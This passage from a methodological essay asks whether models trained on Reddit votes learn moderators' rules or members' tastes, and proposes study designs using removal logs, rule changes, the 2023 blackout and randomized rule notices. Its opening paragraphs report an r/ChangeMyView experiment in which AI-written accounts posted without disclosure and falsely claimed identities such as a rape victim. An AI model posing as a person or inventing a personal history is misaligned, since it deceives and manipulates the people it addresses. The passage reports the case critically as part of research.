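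This rule concerns who wrote a comment and whether they disclosed it. If a person and a model post the same words, only the model's comment breaks the rule. A model's reply could challenge the poster's view politely, as the forum's other rules require, and still be forbidden. Fine-tuning on human comments would, if anything, make a violation more likely, because people have no reason to disclose AI authorship in their own comments, and a model that imitates them will learn to leave the disclosure out.

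First-person claims cause the same problem. Retraction Watch reported that the experiment's accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These statements were false because a model made them, though a member could have made them honestly and been welcomed. The report covers all the accounts together, so possibly none of these comments came from the fine-tuned model.

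While the experiment ran, members appeared to accept the comments. They awarded deltas, gave the accounts more than 10,000 points of karma (Reddit's measure of reputation) and, according to the researchers, never raised concerns that an AI was writing. When the moderators found out, they called the experiment unauthorised, complained to the university and objected that the researchers had manipulated members. Trust was a theme of the roughly 1,500 comments under their announcement. The earlier voters had reacted to the text without knowing its source. A developer who collected highly upvoted comments from r/ChangeMyView before the disclosure could have included some of the experiment's comments as examples of what the community accepts.

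## How to test whether a model learned a rule or a taste

Suppose a model trained for r/science never jokes. It may have learned what moderators leave up (the rule explanation) or what members enjoy reading (the taste explanation). It may also have learned a standard that moderators enforce and members hold as a value (the endorsed-rule explanation). Several study designs could help distinguish these explanations. No published study appears to have carried out any of them in full on a language model, although researchers have collected much of the data needed.

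### Scoring comments that moderators removed

The easiest test would be to train a model on surviving comments and their votes, then have it score jokes that moderators removed. If the model has learned members' tastes, and members enjoy jokes, it should score these about as high as other popular comments. The rule and endorsed-rule explanations both predict low scores. Only high scores would therefore be informative, because low ones could also mean that members find the jokes unfunny.

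The material for this test may already exist. All 15 communities in the VASTU benchmark are among the 100 subreddits in the 2018 study of removals, and the two datasets overlap from May 2016 to February 2017. The public release by Chandrasekharan and Gilbert includes the text of more than two million removed comments. They write that they avoided linking comments to the users who wrote them or to subreddits, but later researchers have sorted the removals by subreddit. Zhan and colleagues drew 5,000 removed and 5,000 surviving comments from each of 15 subreddits, over the same dates as VASTU. *MoMoE* (2025), which tests a combination of moderation models, uses removals from 30 subreddits, including r/DestinyTheGame, r/IAmA, r/personalfinance and r/PoliticalDiscussion, which are also in VASTU.

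Samples of that size would leave little room for chance. If a model could not tell 5,000 removed comments from 5,000 surviving ones, its AUROC would have a standard error of only about 0.006 around 0.5. Interpreting a difference would be harder, for several reasons:

- **Format.** The release also has smaller files sorted by macro norm, with the text in lower case and without numbers or punctuation. A model might score those comments low because they look odd. They mostly contain abuse anyway, so a researcher would have to find the jokes and anecdotes in the main log.
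- **Length.** VASTU leaves out comments of five tokens or fewer, which excludes most bare thanks. A model trained on it has hardly seen such comments, whatever members think of them.
- **Missed violations.** Moderators removed only about one in twenty macro-norm violations in this period, as Park and colleagues estimated. A model trained on survivors has therefore seen plenty of personal attacks, along with their votes.

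A control could test whether the model simply gives unfamiliar text low scores. The researcher would pick a harmless type of comment that members like, such as answers with numbered steps, and withhold every example from training. If the model also scored those answers low, its low scores for removed jokes would be weak evidence that it had learned a rule.

Gerard and Volkova similarly scored comments by their resemblance to accepted ones and compared the scores with votes. But both comments in each of their Reddit test pairs had stayed up, so they could not see how the method scored removed comments.

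### Pairs on which moderators and members disagree

A more direct test would use pairs of comments for which the two explanations predict different choices. For each pair, a panel of members would say which comment they would rather read and, separately, which ones the subreddit should allow. They would answer without knowing which comment moderators removed, how either one scored or which the model preferred.

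| Pair | Rule explanation | Taste explanation | Endorsed-rule explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enjoyable comment that moderators removed and members would also remove, against a dull one that both would keep | Model prefers the dull comment | Model prefers the enjoyable comment | Model prefers the dull comment |
| A comment that moderators removed but members would keep, against one that moderators kept but members would remove, with both equally enjoyable | Model prefers the one moderators kept | No preference | Model prefers the one members would keep |

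The r/ChangeMyView survey suggests that pairs of the second kind exist, since members there often disagreed with moderators about particular comments.

The number of pairs needed depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. To distinguish an agreement rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_0$, the approximate number is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

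The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With $p_0 = 0.50$ and $p_1 = 0.55$, the test needs about 780 pairs. Detecting 60% agreement would take about 194.

Disagreement within the panel increases the number of pairs needed. On r/ChangeMyView, two members judging the same comment gave opposite answers about 30% of the time. Suppose a panel disagreed that often, and each pair had a correct answer that members sometimes missed, independently of one another. Each member would then be right about 82% of the time, and a model that agreed with the correct answers in 55% of pairs would agree with a single member's answers in only 53.2%. The researcher would need about 1,960 pairs, or about 1,160 if the majority of three members decided each one. If members instead want different things, there is no correct answer, and the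 researcher should report how the panel divided.

When the panel and the moderators disagree on every pair, a model that scores 50% may be guessing, or it may give equal weight to what moderators allow and what members like. Adding pairs on which the two groups agree would distinguish these cases, because a model that weighs both would do well on those pairs and a guessing model would not.

The choice of pairs can also bias the result. If a researcher selects comments because one panel enjoyed them, some will have done well by luck, and a new panel will like them less. One group should therefore select the pairs and another should label them. Both panels will still consist of members who have participated under the subreddit's rules, and will lack people who left because of those rules. The model may also choose careful writing regardless of the subreddit, so the researcher should check whether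 removing the subreddit's name from the input changes its choices.

Earlier studies have done parts of this. Kumar and colleagues had people compare models' answers, but asked them to predict upvotes. Koshy and colleagues compared members with moderators, but did not test a model.

### Before and after a rule change

If moderators ban jokes on a known date, a researcher can train one model on comments from before the ban and another on comments from after it. Both models would then score the same jokes and sourced answers. Let $D$ be the average reward for the jokes minus the average reward for the answers. The researcher would compare the change in $D$ with the change in a similar subreddit that kept its rules:

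$$\Delta = (D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})_{\text{changed}} - (D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})_{\text{control}}$$

$\Delta$ should be negative if the rule explanation is right and near zero if the taste explanation is right. But if members already held the standard before the ban and voted accordingly, $D$ should have been low then and should change little afterward. A long-standing dislike of jokes would produce the same result, so the researcher would still have to ask members what they thought the subreddit should allow.

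Suitable dates are available. Leibmann and colleagues identified 6,645 occasions when subreddits added rules, dated each to within a week, and published their rules data. Repeals would also be useful, because a model that had learned only the rule should start to favour jokes again once moderators stopped removing them. *Shaping Online Dialogue* (Fang, Yang and Zhu, 2023) found 948 rule changes in 487 popular subreddits between April 2018 and August 2019, of which 527 added restrictions on content and 180 removed restrictions.

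To study how these changes affected participation, Fang and colleagues matched each subreddit with one that had not changed its rules and shared the most active posters with it. The average number of people a user interacted with rose by 0.57 for each added restriction on content and by 0.80 for each added rule about community values, such as respect for others. Fang and colleagues describe these as increases of 57% and 79% in their discussion, but their results table appears to report changes in a count. Rules about the format and placement of posts were associated with about 18% more posting activity. No type of rule significantly reduced participation.

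The study did not examine votes or what people wrote, so it cannot show whether anyone's tastes changed. But it does suggest a risk in this design, because the comments from before and after a rule change may come from people who interact differently.

Leibmann and colleagues note that moderators often add a rule only after an incident, so the months before the change may be unusual. Moderators may also have been removing jokes for years before they wrote the rule down. If so, the date marks a change in the sidebar, not in enforcement. Models of votes can go out of date within a month, as PrefPalette did, and a control subreddit helps only if its votes drift in the same way.

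### Lapses in moderation

A lapse in moderation could show how members vote on comments that moderators would usually remove. The best-known recent disruption on Reddit, the June 2023 protest by moderators against new charges for access to the site's data, is a poor test because many subreddits went private, which closed them to outsiders, instead of staying open without moderators. According to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), almost 7,000 subreddits went private on 12 June, including r/science and r/funny.

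Posts made after some subreddits reopened may not reflect members' usual tastes either. Platformer's *What we're learning from the Reddit blackout* reports that a handful of subreddits, including r/formula1 and r/videos, labelled themselves not safe for work in protest. Some communities unrelated to pornography began to receive a lot of it. Someone who upvoted pornography in a motor-racing forum may have been supporting the protest.

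Participation changed for longer. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) followed users of third-party Reddit apps, some of which closed because of the charges. These users made 16% fewer comments per day from August to November than from February to May. If their tastes differed from everyone else's, votes would have shifted even where moderators enforced the same rules as before. GroupLens' *The Reddit Blackout* describes the protest's effects on communities as largely unknown.

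Large increases in enforcement have the same problem. After Reddit banned many subreddits at once in 2020, 15.6% of the affected users left the site, according to *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024). Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but about 5% of all the users became much more toxic. A model trained on comments from after the ban would reflect these departures and any change in what people thought acceptable.

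A brief failure of AutoModerator would make a better test. For a few hours, comments that the bot usually removes would stay up and collect votes, before many people had time to leave or organise a protest. If a model trained on ordinary data had learned the members' tastes, it should predict those votes, whereas if it had learned the rule, it should underrate any of the comments that members enjoyed. Downvotes or complaints would make it more plausible that members endorse the rule, although they might just dislike the comments. The test would cover only comments that the bot can catch.

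### Posting the rules at random

A randomised trial avoids the problem of moderators changing rules in response to events. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes one that Matias ran with the moderators of r/science. For 29 days, a bot placed a message about the rules at the top of randomly chosen threads. Moderators adjusted the subreddit's code so that they could not see which threads had the message. In the text, reproduced in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the moderators said that there were 1,200 of them and that they would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice.

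The analysis, published in 2019, covers 2,190 threads about journal articles. Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of staying up. The message raised this by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average. At these rates, newcomers who would have posted 100 comments without the message would post about 170 with it. The number that stayed up would rise from about 52 to 104, and the number that moderators removed would rise from about 48 to 66.

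So the message changed the surviving comments even though the rules and the moderators were the same in every thread. Training data from threads with the message would contain roughly twice as many surviving comments from newcomers as data from threads without it. Matias could not tell whether the message changed how people behaved or which people chose to comment, because his software recorded only accounts that commented.

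The effect may also depend on the kind of thread. An earlier analysis, Matias (2016), included 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, in which posting the rules reduced newcomers' comments by about 65%. The cause of this reversal is unclear because the sample was small and those sessions used a longer message with different instructions.

The trial took place in August and September 2016, when both VASTU and the removal log covered r/science. A researcher who could identify the threads with the message could therefore compare votes on similar jokes with and without it. Lower scores in threads with the message would suggest that voters were enforcing the rule. Equal scores would fit the taste explanation, but they would also fit an endorsed rule if members did not need reminding of a standard they already held.

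This comparison has two weaknesses. Moderators removed jokes from both groups of threads, so few jokes would have collected many votes. The message also attracted newcomers, who may vote differently from regulars, and public data do not show who cast each vote.

### Communities that share members

Another way to hold tastes roughly constant is to compare two subreddits that share many members but have different rules. Fang and colleagues' method of matching subreddits by their active posters could be used to find such pairs. They found rules against jokes in 26 of 100 randomly chosen popular subreddits, so there should be enough pairs with different rules to study.

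A model that has learned members' tastes should rate the same joke similarly in both subreddits, while one that has learned the rules should rate it lower where moderators ban jokes. A lower rating there would also fit the endorsed-rule explanation, because the same person can enjoy jokes in one forum and want them kept out of another. To find out whether members endorse the rule, the researcher would have to ask people who use both forums what each should allow.

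Members who belong to only one of the forums can cause a large difference by themselves. Suppose 60% of the voters in each forum are shared, and they choose a joke over a sourced answer 60% of the time in both. The remaining voters choose the joke 80% of the time in one forum and 30% in the other. Jokes then win 68% of votes in the first forum and 48% in the second, a difference of about 0.83 in Bradley–Terry reward with no rule involved. Shared posters are also only a rough guide to shared voters, since most voters may never comment.

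Comparisons between existing subreddits cannot fully separate the effects of rules from the tastes of the people who join. CU Boulder's *Code Reddit* (2025) describes a study of rules, engagement and incivility in 20 popular news and politics subreddits. People chose which of those subreddits to join, so civil people may have preferred the ones with rules about civility.

Random assignment removes that problem. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* randomly assigned participants to six newly created subreddits for four weeks of discussion. Two were moderated and emphasised civility, two paid people to take part, and two were controls. Members of the moderated and control groups should have started with similar tastes, so later differences in their votes would be due to the moderation or to who dropped out. The discussions probably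 contain too little text to train a language model, but they might be enough to test one. A larger experiment could randomise a ban on jokes in the same way.

### Separating survival from votes

The remaining design uses two scoring models. A survival model estimates the chance $s(x)$ that moderators leave comment $x$ up, and a vote model estimates how well the comment would do with voters, $u(x)$. The researcher then fits the choices of the community-conditioned model with

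$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(a\,[\log s(A) - \log s(B)] + b\,[u(A) - u(B)]\Big)$$

The rule explanation predicts a large $a$ and a small $b$, and the taste explanation predicts the reverse. An endorsed rule could raise both, because members who agree with the rule may also vote by it. To isolate the effect of an endorsed rule, the researcher would have to add a third term based on what a panel of members thought the subreddit should allow.

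Zhan and colleagues trained small models to predict removals, and Goyal and colleagues trained vote models on VASTU. The removal models would need correcting first, because their training data contained as many removed comments as surviving ones. If moderators normally remove 5% of comments, a comment that such a model gives a 90% chance of removal has a corrected $\log s$ of about −0.4, compared with −2.3 uncorrected.

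If the two scores usually rise and fall together, it is hard to tell which one the model follows. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two score differences, the researcher would need about five times as many pairs to get the same precision as with no correlation. If the survival model is less accurate than the vote model, the fit will tend to attribute the influence of survival to votes. The vote model's scores may also partly reflect voters enforcing the rules.

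A researcher can avoid some of these problems by changing the training data directly. The researcher would take a forum that allows jokes, delete 90% of the jokes at random, leave the votes on the rest unchanged, and retrain the model. Because the deletion is random, the surviving jokes should be no better or worse on average than the deleted ones. According to the formula for the ideal DPO model, the log-odds of a joke against a sourced answer should fall by $\log 10$, or about 2.3, for any value of $\beta$. In a separate run, the researcher would keep every comment but relabel enough pairs to lower the estimated taste for jokes by 1. The log-odds should then fall by $1/\beta$, which is 10 when $\beta = 0.1$.

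Real models will probably not match these figures, since training usually stops before they fully fit their pairs. The differences would show how much a given training method responds to removals and to votes. That would help researchers interpret a model trained on a real community, although it would not explain why the community's members voted as they did.

In a related experiment, Gerard and Volkova trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with DPO twice, once on vote labels and once on pairs ranked by acceptance density. Only the source of the labels differed. On held-out pairs, the density-trained model recovered a substantial part of the vote-trained model's accuracy at predicting which answer members had preferred. But the density and the votes both came from comments that had stayed up, so the experiment did not vary what moderators removed.
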